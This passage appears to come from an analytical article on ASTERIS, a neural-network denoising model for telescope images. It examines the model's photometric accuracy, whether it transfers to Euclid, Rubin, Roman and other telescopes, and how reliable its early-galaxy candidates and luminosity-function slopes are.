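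The team produced each image by averaging 800 predictions and traced part of the loss to this averaging. Around faint galaxies, many of the predictions were negative and pulled the average down. Adding a final layer that prevented values below −0.1 moved the peak of the ratio to 0.98.

Removing this bias did not make the measurements more precise. To test precision, Chen and colleagues compared pairs of exposures of the same galaxy in the same filter:

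d = (f₁ − f₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two brightness measurements, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their original uncertainties. If those uncertainties are correct, d has a spread of 1 before cleaning. With the new layer, the spread remained about 1.

The team then trained the network further with two penalties, one for disagreement between the paired exposures and one for changing the original brightness. This reduced the spread to 0.53 overall and 0.42 for the faintest galaxies, and the median brightness ratio was 1.03. Without the second penalty, a network could make the pairs agree by dimming everything. Agreement still doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a prior could pull both measurements towards the same wrong value. Chen and co-authors acknowledge that their method recovers "the most probable image under the learned prior, not the true one".

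Some bias also remained between filters. The median ratio rose from about 0.85 at the blue end to 0.98 at the red end, a difference of about 0.15 magnitudes. This shifted an index of stellar age by 6 to 7%. With one definition of the index, 18% of the galaxies moved between the "red" and "blue" classes, although some of these changes may have corrected errors caused by noise.

The 0.36 figure doesn't apply to ASTERIS, which doesn't hide pixels and uses eight exposures instead of one. The team's forced photometry also found no comparable loss. But the lesson about image quality is still relevant, because the higher structural similarity scores for spiral arms and the lensed arc are evidence about shape and don't establish that the brightness is right.

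A small bias in one filter would change a galaxy's measured colours, and astronomers estimate its redshift from those colours. Guo and colleagues describe their forced photometry for one filter, at 1.15 micrometres, but the JADES Origins Field data cover 14 filters, with 12 to 60 exposures each. The team used separate models for short and long wavelengths.

Vaheb and colleagues directly compared detection and pixel accuracy. They trained the same small U-Net in several ways on simulated images, where they knew every source. One of their methods, Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator (SURE), estimates the network's error from a single noisy image with a known noise level. Another, Noise2Self, hides pixels much as Noise2Void does. The table gives their results with a simple noise model.

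| Image or training method | Real sources found | Share of detections that were false | Mean squared pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 50.4% | 3.3% | 1,112 |
| Clean targets | 56.9% | 0.5% | 25 |
| Noise2Noise | 56.5% | 0.3% | 28 |
| SURE | 52.3% | 0.3% | 32 |
| Noise2Self | 53.3% | 0.1% | 7,436 |

Better source detection does not necessarily mean better photometry. Noise2Self found more sources than a search of the noisy image, with fewer false detections, but its pixel errors were almost seven times larger because it suppressed much of the real light.

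The results for Noise2Noise are more encouraging for ASTERIS, which extends it. Noise2Noise performed almost as well as training with clean targets, as it had in its original tests on photographs. It produced fewer false detections when trained on absolute error than on squared error (0.3% compared with 0.5%), which fits the Tsinghua team's reason for including an absolute-error term.

The Toronto-led study also varied the detection threshold for each method, which the main ASTERIS comparison did not do. With false detections limited to 1%, a search of the noisy images found at most about 38% of the sources, while a search after cleaning with one version of Noise2Noise found 63%. In these simulations, the advantage of cleaning did not come from a threshold that suited only the cleaned images.

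The gains were smaller on real images. Vaheb and colleagues trained a network on simulated space images, then adapted it to real exposures with SURE. On Hubble images, the share of catalogued sources it detected rose from 31.1% to 35.7%. On images from the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope, a ground-based observatory, the share rose only from 20.3% to 20.8%, and false detections increased slightly. These percentages can't be used to predict how well ASTERIS will perform, because it trains on real exposures from the same camera whose images it will clean. The researchers also limit their conclusions to detection and don't recommend their images for precise photometry or shape measurements without further tests.

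### Tests that would reveal false or missing sources

The most direct test is a fuller version of the Tsinghua team's test with artificial point sources. It would cover every filter in use, include extended galaxies, and report the average error and the scatter at each magnitude.

The artificial sources must go into the individual exposures before cleaning. For the JADES Origins Field, Guo and colleagues describe adding 200,000 artificial galaxies of various shapes to the combined images and then repeating the detection and photometry. They don't mention running ASTERIS again. If they added the galaxies after cleaning, the test would measure how well the search program worked on the finished images, but not whether the network had dimmed or erased any.

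A second test is to clean two separate sets of exposures of the same field. In the simplified sky, about 85 empty positions exceeded 4 in one image, but the expected number exceeding 4 in both of two independent images is less than 0.01. A false source created from random noise would therefore almost always appear in only one set. Scattered light or another fault fixed to one position on the sky could still appear in both.

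The GLIMPSE images are well suited to this test because their 168 exposures can form 21 separate sets of eight. The test is harder to run on the JADES Origins Field, where some filters have only 12 exposures. Astronomers could divide those into three sets of four and use the four-exposure version of ASTERIS, but each set would be shallower, so the faintest real sources might not appear in more than one.

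Astronomers can also look for false sources in inverted images. They would subtract the average sky, reverse the sign of every pixel, and then run the network. Real sources would become dark dips, so any bright source in the output would be false. This works only if the noise is roughly symmetric, and cosmic-ray hits would need separate treatment because they always add light.

### Code, data and replication

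Outside researchers have what they need to carry out these tests. The team's code is on GitHub. The Zenodo archive contains the version of the code used for the paper, demonstration data, the Subaru images, and trained models for Webb's NIRCam and Subaru's MOIRCS camera. The Webb exposures are in the telescope's public archive, and a data file with the paper lists the candidate galaxies and their positions. Researchers could rerun the published analysis or apply the trained model to new Webb images without retraining it.

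As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of the ASTERIS results or a test of its photometry.

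## Which telescopes can ASTERIS be used on?

The Tsinghua team has run ASTERIS on images from two cameras, NIRCam on Webb and MOIRCS on the Subaru telescope, and had to train it separately for each. The method should work on any telescope that takes many exposures of the same field with a stable camera. A trained network is much harder to transfer between telescopes, so a new telescope would first have to collect its own training images.

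Xinhua and Deng leave this out when they say the model works across platforms. Their claim depends on the Subaru trial, the only published test on a telescope other than Webb.

### The Subaru trial

MOIRCS (Multi-Object Infrared Camera and Spectrograph) observes from the summit of Mauna Kea in Hawaii, where the atmosphere blurs every star and adds far more background light than Webb receives in space. Guo and colleagues took eight 3-second exposures in the Ks band, a filter centred at 2.15 micrometres, and used ASTERIS to combine them. They checked the result against a co-added image of the same field from the same camera, with a total exposure of 2,088 seconds.

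The long image has 87 times the exposure time of the short stack, so by the square-root rule it should reach about 2.4 magnitudes deeper. Almost any real source that ASTERIS could recover from 24 seconds of exposure should be easy to see in the long image. A source that is missing from the long image is probably a false detection.

The team first tried the network it had trained on Webb images. That network reduced the noise but introduced several false sources. The team then used the same procedure to train a new network on Subaru images, and this one recovered faint sources with few false ones.

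The Subaru training images were taken in May and June 2017 and in April and September 2024, and the test images in February 2025. The new network worked on the test images even though they were taken about five months after the last training images, which suggests that a camera's noise can stay similar enough for a network to remain usable for some time. The training data came from the Ks filter and two narrow filters at 2.083 and 2.165 micrometres, so the trial covers only a small part of the infrared.

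There is much less evidence for Subaru than for Webb. For Webb, the team published curves of completeness and purity at each magnitude, based on 50,000 artificial sources. For Subaru, it published example images of one group of faint sources and a plot of brightness along a line through them. It did not say how many "few" means, and these examples don't show whether the gain was one magnitude or a third of one.

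A caption in the supplement attributes both cleaned Subaru images to the Webb-trained network. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the caption also identifies the better image as one from the main paper, where the text makes clear that it came from the Subaru-trained network.

The test also used only a 24-second stack, so it doesn't test how ASTERIS handles leftover errors from sky subtraction and scattered light. Those errors matter much more in deep ground-based surveys, because hours of exposure average down the random noise. By contrast, the Webb tests included the full 39 hours of GLIMPSE data in one filter.

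Repeating the artificial-source test on Subaru images would settle much of this. If the long image is made up of 3-second exposures, it contains 696 of them, more than four times as many as the team had for the Webb test.

### Why a trained network is tied to its camera

Guo and colleagues attribute the false sources to the brighter sky and the blur from the atmosphere. Stars in Subaru's images were typically about 0.7 arcseconds wide, roughly ten times as wide as in a Webb image at the same wavelength. A star is about six pixels across in MOIRCS images, which have pixels of about 0.12 arcseconds, but is a sharp peak only one or two pixels across in the team's Webb images, which have pixels of 0.04 arcseconds.

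A network that has learned to keep narrow peaks would probably keep some narrow noise peaks in a Subaru image, even though every real star in that image is wider. This would explain the false sources, but the team didn't test the effects of blur and sky brightness separately.

Telescopes also differ in their detectors. Many record visible light with charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which move the charge from all their pixels, step by step, to a few shared amplifiers. *Denoising the Deep Sky* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the patterns this produces. Each segment of the detector has its own offset and sensitivity, some charge is left behind on the way to the amplifier, and drifts in the electronics create stripes. At longer wavelengths, reflections inside the silicon add interference fringes. Calibration removes much of this structure, but what remains differs between cameras.

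NIRCam and MOIRCS use infrared detectors made of mercury cadmium telluride, which read each pixel through its own small amplifier. The published tests of ASTERIS therefore include no CCD images. This gap is important because Rubin, Xuntian and one of Euclid's two cameras use CCDs.

Liu and colleagues create training data differently. They use a camera's calibration images to build a mathematical model of its noise, then add artificial noise to averaged exposures to make pairs of noisy and nearly clean images. This reduces the need for many aligned exposures, but it still requires measurements of the particular camera.

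The Webb tests give some idea of when a network needs retraining. NIRCam has eight detectors for wavelengths below about 2.5 micrometres and two for longer ones, and the team trained one network for each group. For the GLIMPSE images at 1.15 micrometres, it trained the network on data from five of the short-wavelength detectors and tested it on data from the other three. A network can therefore work on a detector that wasn't used in its training, if the detector is of the same type and in the same camera.

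The team also tried ASTERIS on Medium Bands, Mega Science, a Webb survey of a galaxy cluster. They used this survey only for testing because most filters had just eight exposures, too few for training. Its exposures lasted about 8.5 minutes, while most of those in the training data lasted between 12 and 46 minutes. Some of its filters, including one at 0.7 micrometres, were absent from the training data. The team found the model generally applicable to these images, although here too the evidence consists of example images and brightness profiles.

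Guo and colleagues don't report how the short-wavelength and long-wavelength networks perform on each other's images, so their use of two networks doesn't prove that a single network would have failed. They recommend training on each new instrument's own data.

The easiest next use is on other NIRCam surveys, because the trained networks are already public. Webb's other cameras would need new networks. Researchers might be able to adapt the Webb network to a different telescope using a smaller set of new images, much as the AstroSURE team adapted a network from simulated images to real ones. The Tsinghua team has not reported trying this.

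### The claim about wavelengths

The range Deng gave, 500 nanometres to 5 micrometres, covers the Webb and Subaru images together. Xinhua and CGTN reported it as an extension of Webb's own range.

This may be a translation error. The verb in the Chinese sentence means "extend" as in a range extending from one wavelength to another, not as in someone widening the range.

NIRCam already covered 0.6 to 5.0 micrometres before ASTERIS existed, according to *NIRCam Filters*, a guide from the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates Webb.

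The range itself is also slightly wrong. NIRCam's filter names give the approximate central wavelength in hundredths of a micrometre, followed by a letter for the width, so F070W is a wide filter near 0.70 micrometres and F480M is a medium one near 4.80. These are the shortest- and longest-wavelength filters in the paper. STScI lists the wavelengths at which each filter's transmission falls to half its peak:

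| Filter | Lower edge (micrometres) | Upper edge (micrometres) | Use in the ASTERIS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| F070W | 0.624 | 0.781 | Testing only |
| F090W | 0.795 | 1.005 | Training and testing |
| F444W | 3.881 | 4.982 | Training and testing |
| F480M | 4.662 | 4.973 | Training and testing |

The upper limit of 5 micrometres is right, but the lower limit should be about 0.62 micrometres rather than 0.5, because none of these filters lets through a useful amount of light at 0.5 micrometres. The Subaru trial doesn't extend the range that low, since its three filters are all near 2 micrometres. The training data start at about 0.8 micrometres, which is above even the 0.62 limit.

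The error of about 120 nanometres in the press's range hardly matters for Webb, but it matters more for future telescopes. Rubin and Xuntian will take many of their images in blue, green and ultraviolet light, where ASTERIS has no published test. At the other end of the range, "mid-infrared" could suggest that the team has used Webb's MIRI camera, which observes from about 5 to 28 micrometres, but the paper contains no MIRI images.

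### What a new telescope must supply

The Webb work provides a practical list of requirements.

| Requirement | Amount for NIRCam |
|---|---|
| Exposures for training | At least 16 of the same field |
| Exposures for use | 8, or 4 with the smaller version |
| Training examples | 60,000 pairs of small image blocks |
| Alignment | All exposures on one pixel grid, matched to a star or galaxy catalogue |
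| Training time | About 26 hours per network on four graphics processors |
| Running time | About 18 seconds for 1,650 × 1,650 pixels, on the same hardware |

The four-exposure version would presumably need only eight exposures for training. The minimum of 16 may not be completely strict, because the team's list of training data includes one filter with only 15 exposures.

A survey doesn't have to reach 16 exposures everywhere. A handful of very deep fields was enough for Webb's 60,000 training pairs, because each block is only about 5 arcseconds wide and the software can draw many different sets of exposures from the same stack. Astronomers using a new telescope could observe one or two fields many times, train the network on them, and use it on the rest of the survey with only four or eight exposures per field. The training fields would have to resemble the rest of the survey. Sparse fields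 of distant galaxies, for example, would be poor training data for the crowded plane of the Milky Way.

The telescope's archive also has to keep the individual calibrated exposures, not only the finished co-additions.

Stability is harder to quantify. Noise2Noise requires the scene to stay the same between exposures, and that includes the blur. A space telescope nearly meets this requirement. On the ground, the blur changes from minute to minute, so the same star can look sharp in one exposure and broad in the next. The network can then only learn to predict an average blur. Observers could select exposures with similar blur, but they would have fewer to use.

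If engineers replace a detector or change its electronics, the noise may change enough to require a new network. Once suitable exposures exist, retraining takes about 104 processor-hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars at typical rental prices.

For a very large survey, running the network takes much more computation than training it. At the published speed, four processors clean about 150,000 pixels of sky per second. Rubin plans to survey about 18,000 square degrees with pixels 0.2 arcseconds wide, or 5.8 trillion pixels. Cleaning one image of that whole area, in one filter, would take four processors about 450 days and 400 processors four or five days. A major observatory could manage this, but not every time new exposures arrived.

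### MUST

Tsinghua University's announcement names only one future host for ASTERIS, the MUltiplexed Survey Telescope (MUST). This is an odd choice for an image-cleaning model because MUST is designed to record spectra. *From Large Telescopes to the MUltiplexed Survey Telescope (MUST)* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 6.5-metre telescope that will do this for more than 20,000 objects at once.

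The telescope will use small robots to place the end of an optical fibre on each target. Each fibre collects light from a circle 1.2 arcseconds across and carries it about 45 metres to one of 40 spectrographs. The light mixes on the way, so the detector records how bright the object is at each wavelength but not what it looks like. The only cameras that Cai and colleagues describe on the focal plate are for guiding the telescope and checking its optics, and neither task requires deep images of faint galaxies.

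ASTERIS could in principle clean the raw data from the spectrographs. Each spectrograph splits the light into three channels, each with a CCD of about 4,000 × 4,000 pixels, on which about 500 spectra appear side by side as narrow stripes. The raw data are therefore images, with noise patterns that a network could learn. The team would have to train new networks on at least 16 exposures with each fibre staying on the same target. They could do this for a few test fields, but a survey normally moves its fibres to new targets as soon as the spectra are good enough.

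False signals would also be more damaging. MUST will measure the redshifts of many distant galaxies from the Lyman-alpha line, light that hydrogen emits at 0.1216 micrometres. If a network made a noise peak at 0.486 micrometres look like this line, astronomers could assign the galaxy a redshift of 3 and place it billions of light-years from its true position. The published ASTERIS tests measure how well it preserves stars and galaxies in images, but don't cover narrow lines in spectra.

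ASTERIS could more plausibly help astronomers choose MUST's targets. The telescope can't discover galaxies by itself, because astronomers must know where to put its fibres. They will take the positions from imaging surveys, and ASTERIS could clean the survey images first.

ASTERIS could be more useful to MUST for measuring the colours of galaxies that are already bright enough to observe than for finding more galaxies. Cai and colleagues expect imaging surveys to have recorded more than 30 billion galaxies by 2030, while MUST aims to measure about 100 million galaxies and quasars, or one for every 300. Galaxies a magnitude fainter would also take much longer to observe, since splitting light into a spectrum leaves very little at each wavelength. Better colour measurements could help astronomers select distant galaxies, which they identify partly by their absence from the bluest filters. A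 deeper blue image makes that absence more convincing, but this would work only if the network preserved colours accurately.

None of this can happen at MUST itself for several years. In their May 2026 review, Cai and colleagues describe the telescope as in detailed design and early production, with the spectrographs and fibre system still in preliminary design. Ling reports in the *South China Morning Post* article *How China is working to turn Saishiteng Mountain into the world's largest* that groundwork and mirror polishing are under way, with first light targeted for 2030.

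### Euclid, Rubin, Roman and Xuntian

Four large imaging surveys are a more natural fit for ASTERIS, and Cai and colleagues name all of them among the surveys that make a telescope like MUST necessary. Neither the four projects nor the Tsinghua team appears to have announced a plan to use ASTERIS in these surveys. The assessment below compares the surveys' observing plans with the model's requirements. The exposure counts are approximate design values, which can change once a survey is running.

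| Telescope | Exposures of one field in one filter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid | 4 in the wide survey; more than 100 planned in the deep fields | Launched in 2023 and surveying |
| Rubin | About 6 to 18 per year, depending on the filter | Ten-year survey due to begin soon, as of early 2026 |
| Roman | About 6 in the wide survey; dozens in the supernova survey | Launch due by May 2027, as of early 2026 |
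| Xuntian (CSST) | 2 in most filters; about 8 in the deep fields | Under construction; launch expected around 2027 |

ASTERIS could be tried soonest on Euclid, a European space telescope. Euclid's survey covers billions of galaxies across a third of the sky, according to an early-2026 release from ESA/Hubble, a European Space Agency site. The wide survey takes four exposures of each field, the same number used by the smaller version of ASTERIS, which gained about 0.7 magnitudes on Webb. Euclid also repeatedly observes its deep fields and a calibration field, and these images could provide the training data.

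Gaps between Euclid's detectors leave some parts of each field with only three exposures, and ASTERIS needs an even number. Copying one exposure to make a fourth could create false sources, as it did in the team's tests. Those areas would need either a two-exposure version of ASTERIS, which the team has not built, or ordinary co-addition. The final map would therefore have patches of different depth. Euclid also has separate visible and infrared cameras, and would need at least one network for each. The visible camera is mainly for measuring galaxy shapes for gravitational lensing, which requires far more accuracy than finding faint objects.

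The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will have by far the most exposures. Its original design calls for about 800 visits to each field over ten years, divided among six filters. On average, the red and infrared filters would reach 16 exposures after roughly one year, the green filter after two, and the ultraviolet filter after three. Rubin's camera has 189 CCDs from two manufacturers, so it might need two networks, much as NIRCam did.

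Rubin's changing blur is a problem at first but becomes easier to handle as the survey grows. With 184 visits in one filter, astronomers could co-add the exposures in eight groups of 23, and the average blur would be nearly the same in each group. By then, however, the co-added image would already be very deep, and errors that averaging can't remove might limit it more than random noise. Astronomers also use Rubin to look for things that change, such as exploding stars and moving asteroids, but ASTERIS tends to suppress a signal that appears in only one exposure, so it would suit only images of the unchanging sky.

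Roman, NASA's next large space telescope, looks like the best technical match for ASTERIS. It will observe from above the atmosphere, mainly in the near-infrared, with detectors made of the same material as NIRCam's. Its wide survey should provide about six exposures in each filter. The team has already run the four-exposure version of ASTERIS on seven exposures by co-adding some of them first, and could do the same with six. Roman's supernova survey could provide training data, since it will return to the same fields every few days for about two years.

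Roman will launch by May 2027, according to ESA/Hubble. NASA had hoped to launch it as early as autumn 2026, but even then the telescope would barely have finished its first checks by early December. Simulated images could help the team prepare its software, but the team could not use them to tell whether a network trained on Webb data would work on Roman without retraining. This is worth testing because the detectors are similar, although Roman's pixels are more than three times as wide as those of NIRCam's short-wavelength detectors.

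Xuntian, also called the China Space Station Telescope (CSST), has a 2-metre mirror and will fly in the same orbit as China's space station. Its sharp images and the steady conditions in space would suit ASTERIS, but most of the wide survey will get only two exposures in each filter, too few even for the smaller version. The deep fields will get about eight, enough to use the standard version but not to train it. To train it, the project would need to observe at least one field 16 or more times, and even then only a small part of the survey would benefit.

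## What can ASTERIS show about the first galaxies?

Of the subjects on Xinhua's list, the Tsinghua team has so far used ASTERIS only for "cosmic origins", which in practice means galaxies that existed roughly 200 to 500 million years after the Big Bang. No telescope that collects light can observe the Big Bang itself, because hot gas kept light from travelling freely for about the first 380,000 years.

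Faint galaxies from this period interest astronomers because their numbers depend on how easily small clouds of gas could form stars, which is still poorly understood. Their ultraviolet light may also have caused much of reionisation, the process that stripped electrons from the hydrogen between galaxies.

### The Lyman-break method

Hydrogen between the galaxies absorbs almost all of an early galaxy's light at wavelengths shorter than 0.1216 micrometres, the wavelength of the Lyman-alpha line. This leaves a sharp edge in the spectrum, called the Lyman break. The expansion of the universe moves the edge to 0.1216 × (1 + z) micrometres, so for a galaxy at redshift z = 9.5 it reaches Webb at about 1.28 micrometres. The galaxy appears only in filters at longer wavelengths, so astronomers call it a dropout and name the type after the filter in which the light disappears.

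| Dropout filter | Redshift | Observed wavelength of the break (micrometres) | Time after the Big Bang (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F115W | 9 to 12 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 540 to 360 |
| F150W | 12 to 16 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 360 to 240 |
| F200W | 16 to 22.5 | 2.1 to 2.9 | 240 to 150 |

Guo and colleagues adapted their selection rules from an earlier study of the same field. A candidate had to be at least 1.3 magnitudes fainter in the dropout filter than in the next wide filter, which means at least 70% of the light had disappeared. It also had to be more than 2σ above the noise in every wide filter at longer wavelengths, and more than 5σ above it in over half of them. The team rejected objects that appeared in any wide filter at shorter wavelengths, and objects that were too red.

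The team next ran EAZY, a program that compares an object's brightness in all 14 filters with model galaxies at redshifts between 0.01 and 22.5. An F115W dropout stayed on the list if more than half of its redshift probability lay at redshift 8 or above. For F150W and F200W dropouts, the minimum redshifts were 11 and 15. The team then looked at each object and removed those contaminated by image faults or bright neighbours.

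Depth matters most in the dropout filter. To show that a galaxy of magnitude 30 has a break of 1.3 magnitudes, astronomers need a dropout-filter image deep enough to detect a source of magnitude 31.3. Otherwise, the galaxy might be missing only because the image is too shallow.

### How a nearer galaxy can look like a distant one

Many nearer galaxies have a similar edge in their spectra, the Balmer break, at a wavelength of about 0.365 micrometres. It comes from hydrogen in the atmospheres of stars, and its wavelength is three times that of the Lyman break. A Balmer break at redshift z₁ therefore appears at the same observed wavelength as a Lyman break at redshift z₂ when

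1 + z₂ = 3 × (1 + z₁)

A galaxy at redshift 2.5 can thus be mistaken for one at 9.5. *JWST CAPERS* (Donnan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2026), a survey that took spectra of early-galaxy candidates, found that many of the false candidates fell close to this line.

The best way to tell the two apart is to look for light on the short-wavelength side of the break. A Balmer break only dims that light, while the hydrogen between galaxies removes nearly all of it. If the object is faint, though, the dimmed light may be too weak to detect above the noise.

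Guo and colleagues describe a source that appeared to be an early galaxy until ASTERIS cleaned the images. In the co-added images, its signal-to-noise ratio in the 0.9-micrometre filter was below 2, and its best-fitting redshift was 9.45. After cleaning, the ratio rose to 4.7 and the best-fitting redshift fell to 2.08. If the galaxy were at redshift 9.45, light arriving at 0.9 micrometres would have left it at 0.086 micrometres, and hydrogen would have absorbed it. At redshift 2.08, the light would have left at 0.29 micrometres, a wavelength that hydrogen does not absorb.

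The source has no spectrum, so the lower redshift is also an estimate. But the example is encouraging because the cleaning removed an object from the list, and a network that only added false faint galaxies would be unlikely to do that.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a galaxy at redshift 2 emits weak light that reaches Webb at 0.9 micrometres, and the network removes that light as noise. The cleaned image would then show a dropout, and astronomers would count the nearer galaxy among the early ones. Losing a little light would be harmless in most searches for faint objects, but this search uses missing light as its main evidence. The team's photometry test found no systematic dimming, but the team describes the test for only one filter.

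### The search in the JADES Origins Field

To find candidates, the team combined the cleaned images from three filters, at 2.77, 3.56 and 4.44 micrometres, and ran Source Extractor on the result. It then measured each source in all 14 filters. Guo and colleagues report 5σ limits of 30.9 to 31.6 magnitudes, depending on the filter, an improvement on the 30.3 to 30.8 reached in earlier work.

The search found 162 candidates: 125 F115W dropouts, 33 F150W dropouts and four F200W dropouts. The total is about three times the earlier count for the field, and 75% of the candidates were absent from the two earlier searches the team used for comparison.

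The team recovered every candidate that both earlier searches had listed, along with the galaxies in the field that already had spectra. One of these is JADES-GS-z14-0, an unusually bright early galaxy. *JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey (JADES) Data Release 5* (Hainline, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) lists its redshift as 14.18, measured from its spectrum. The ASTERIS estimate from images was close, at 14.32, but this galaxy is far brighter than the new candidates.

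The published list appears to contain one object twice. Entries 14642 and 40044 are 0.04 arcseconds apart, the width of one pixel, and have redshifts of 12.12 and 12.11. Removing one would reduce the total to 161 and barely affect the main result.

Astronomers compare galaxies at different distances by their absolute magnitude, the brightness each would have from a standard distance. For early galaxies they use ultraviolet light and write this as M_UV. Brighter galaxies have lower values, so a galaxy at −16 is fainter than one at −17. The faintest ASTERIS candidates are at about −16, one magnitude fainter than the faintest in the earlier searches, and emit about 1/80 as much ultraviolet light as JADES-GS-z14-0.

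The four F200W dropouts have estimated redshifts of 17.08, 18.42, 18.54 and 21.04. If confirmed, each would break the record for the highest redshift measured from a galaxy's spectrum, which was 14.44 in autumn 2026. The fit gives a 90% probability that the candidate at 17.08 is at high redshift. The alternative is that it is a small, very dusty galaxy at redshift 2.1.

That 90% assumes that every redshift is equally likely before the fit, but faint galaxies at low redshift are much more common than galaxies at redshift 17. If a low-redshift galaxy were ten times as likely as a distant one before the fit, the probability that the candidate is distant would fall from 90% to 47%. In the CAPERS survey, a candidate with an estimated redshift of about 17 proved to be at 3.66. The four F200W dropouts are the weakest candidates on the ASTERIS list, and the team did not use them in its main statistical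 result.

### Counting galaxies by brightness

That result is the luminosity function, which gives the number of galaxies of each brightness in a standard volume of space. Its usual mathematical form is the Schechter function:

number at luminosity L ∝ (L/L\*)^α × exp(−L/L\*)

The exponential term makes galaxies much brighter than L\* rare. Below L\*, the curve is nearly a power law, and the number of galaxies grows by a factor of 10^(−0.4(α + 1)) for each magnitude fainter, where α is the faint-end slope.

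Guo and colleagues found a slope of −2.45 for redshifts of about 9 to 12 and −2.28 for 12 to 16, which means there are 3.8 and 3.3 times as many galaxies at each magnitude fainter. A galaxy one magnitude fainter emits 2.5 times less light, so with a slope of −2.45 the total light still grows by a factor of 1.5 per magnitude. If the trend continued, most of the ultraviolet light would come from galaxies too faint for the survey to detect.

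The slopes are similar to other measurements. *A GLIMPSE of the 99%* (2026), a study of very faint early galaxies, reports that nearly all surveys of redshifts 9 to 15 find slopes of about −2.2 to −2.5. GLIMPSE is the most useful comparison because its field contains the galaxy cluster Abell S1063, whose gravity magnifies the galaxies behind it. *The first GLIMPSE of the faint galaxy population at Cosmic Dawn* (2025) used this magnification to measure galaxies as faint as magnitude −14, two magnitudes fainter than the ASTERIS limit. Its slopes agree within the errors with another survey's values of −2.30 and −2.19. *Tilting at the Turnover* (2026) analyzed the same cluster with different software and a different lens model and found consistent slopes at redshifts 9 and 11.

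Lensing and noise removal have different weaknesses, so their agreement supports the ASTERIS result for the slope of the population as a whole, but it does not confirm any particular candidate.

#### Why the counts exceed some predictions

The team found more faint galaxies than the theoretical comparison models predict. Many models include strong feedback, in which radiation and exploding stars drive gas out of a small galaxy and slow star formation. If feedback was weaker in the early universe, or small galaxies turned gas into stars more efficiently, there would be more galaxies at a given brightness. Short bursts of star formation would have a similar effect, because they would briefly make a small galaxy bright enough to detect.

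Some of the models in the comparison already include efficient or bursty star formation, which theorists proposed to explain an unexpectedly high number of bright early galaxies. A model can match the bright galaxies and still fail for the faint ones. Predictions for galaxies fainter than −16 also differ by several orders of magnitude, according to *JWST's GLIMPSE* (2025), an overview of that survey. An excess over a few models may therefore point to a problem with those models, but it doesn't contradict the general theory of how galaxies form.

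A third explanation is that some of the ASTERIS candidates are not early galaxies. The size of the excess depends on how many are real and on how accurately the team corrected for the galaxies it missed.

### How accurate are the counts?

The team used its test with artificial galaxies to estimate how many real galaxies it had missed. Even among bright artificial galaxies, it recovered at most about 78%, because some overlapped with other objects. In the faintest part of each luminosity function, at magnitude −16.1 for F115W dropouts and −16.5 for F150W dropouts, it recovered only about 10% on average.

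Where the estimated completeness is 10%, each galaxy found counts as roughly ten. If the true completeness were 7%, each should count as 14, and if it were 15%, as fewer than seven. Each false detection also adds about ten galaxies to the total. The 10% estimate may not account for sources that the network itself removed, because the team apparently added the artificial galaxies after cleaning the images.

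The field covers 9.08 square arcminutes, about one-eightieth of the area of the full Moon. Galaxies cluster, so a small field may contain an unusually dense or empty region. The team estimates that this effect, called cosmic variance, adds an uncertainty of about 20%. It should change the overall number of galaxies more than the slope, since a dense region usually has more galaxies of every brightness.

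The published errors on the slopes, ±0.03 and ±0.02, look much too small. With N galaxies whose magnitudes have a standard deviation s, random counting error alone gives an uncertainty in α of roughly

1 / (0.92 × s × √N)

The magnitudes of the 125 F115W dropouts have a standard deviation of about 0.62, which gives an uncertainty of ±0.16 in the faint-end slope of the luminosity function. For the 33 F150W dropouts, the standard deviation is about 0.74 and the uncertainty is ±0.26. The published errors may measure only how closely the fitted curve passes through the binned points. The team also fixed L\* at a value from earlier work because the sample had too few bright galaxies to measure L\*.

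*Galaxy Luminosity Functions at z~7-10 from Four Years of JWST Observations* (Sun and Yan, 2026) gives a slope of −2.36 ± 0.16 at a redshift of about 10. The study had 2,396 candidates from nine fields covering about 115 times the area of the JADES Origins Field. With realistic errors, the ASTERIS slope agrees well with this result, but it is too uncertain to reveal small differences between models or show that the slope changed between the two periods.

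Sun and Yan also reduced their counts according to the share of candidates that spectra had shown to be false. Guo and colleagues describe no such correction. If the share of false candidates were the same at every brightness, removing them would not change the slope. But if it rose from 20% at magnitude −18 to 60% at −16, removing them would change the slope from −2.45 to about −2.07, and much of the apparent excess of faint galaxies would disappear.

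### Training on the same images

The network that cleaned the JADES Origins Field images was also trained on data from that field. The team's list of training data includes both of the field's observing programmes, with images from every detector.

Noise2Noise requires the noise in the input and the target to be independent. The noise was independent within each training step, but the same exposure could be an input in one pass through the data and a target in the next. In the 0.9-micrometre filter, all the sets came from the same 18 exposures.

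A network that learned to recognise a particular patch of sky could lower its training error by reproducing the average of those 18 exposures. That average still has about 0.24 times the noise of a single exposure, so the network would preserve chance bumps as though they were real light. The test with artificial sources in GLIMPSE would not reveal the problem, because the network was not trained on those backgrounds.

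Large-scale memorisation is unlikely because the software rotated and flipped the training images, varied the sets of exposures, and made only about ten passes through the data. The selection rules also require an F115W dropout to appear in five wide filters, and a random bump is unlikely to occur at the same position in all of them. Two of those filters, at 2.00 and 3.56 micrometres, had only 12 exposures of this field, too few for training, so the network could not have memorised their noise.

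A smaller effect is more plausible. If the network preserved some noise in certain filters but not others, it would slightly change a galaxy's measured colours and therefore its estimated redshift. The team could check for this by training new networks without this field's exposures and repeating the search.

### How many candidates are likely to be impostors?

Recent surveys have taken spectra of hundreds of early-galaxy candidates, but their error rates differ widely.

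| Survey | Candidates with reliable spectra | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Donnan and colleagues (CAPERS) | 183 | 74% were below redshift 8.5 |
| Sun and Yan, F115W dropouts in all fields | 99 | 32% |
| Sun and Yan, F115W dropouts in GOODS-South | 19 | 11% |
| Austin and colleagues | 293 | 4.3% had badly wrong redshifts |

The CAPERS rate is high by design. Donnan and colleagues wanted to find out which selection rules work, so they included any object that at least one of several catalogues placed above redshift 8.5. About 7% of the candidates selected in only one catalogue were correct, compared with nearly all of those selected in five.

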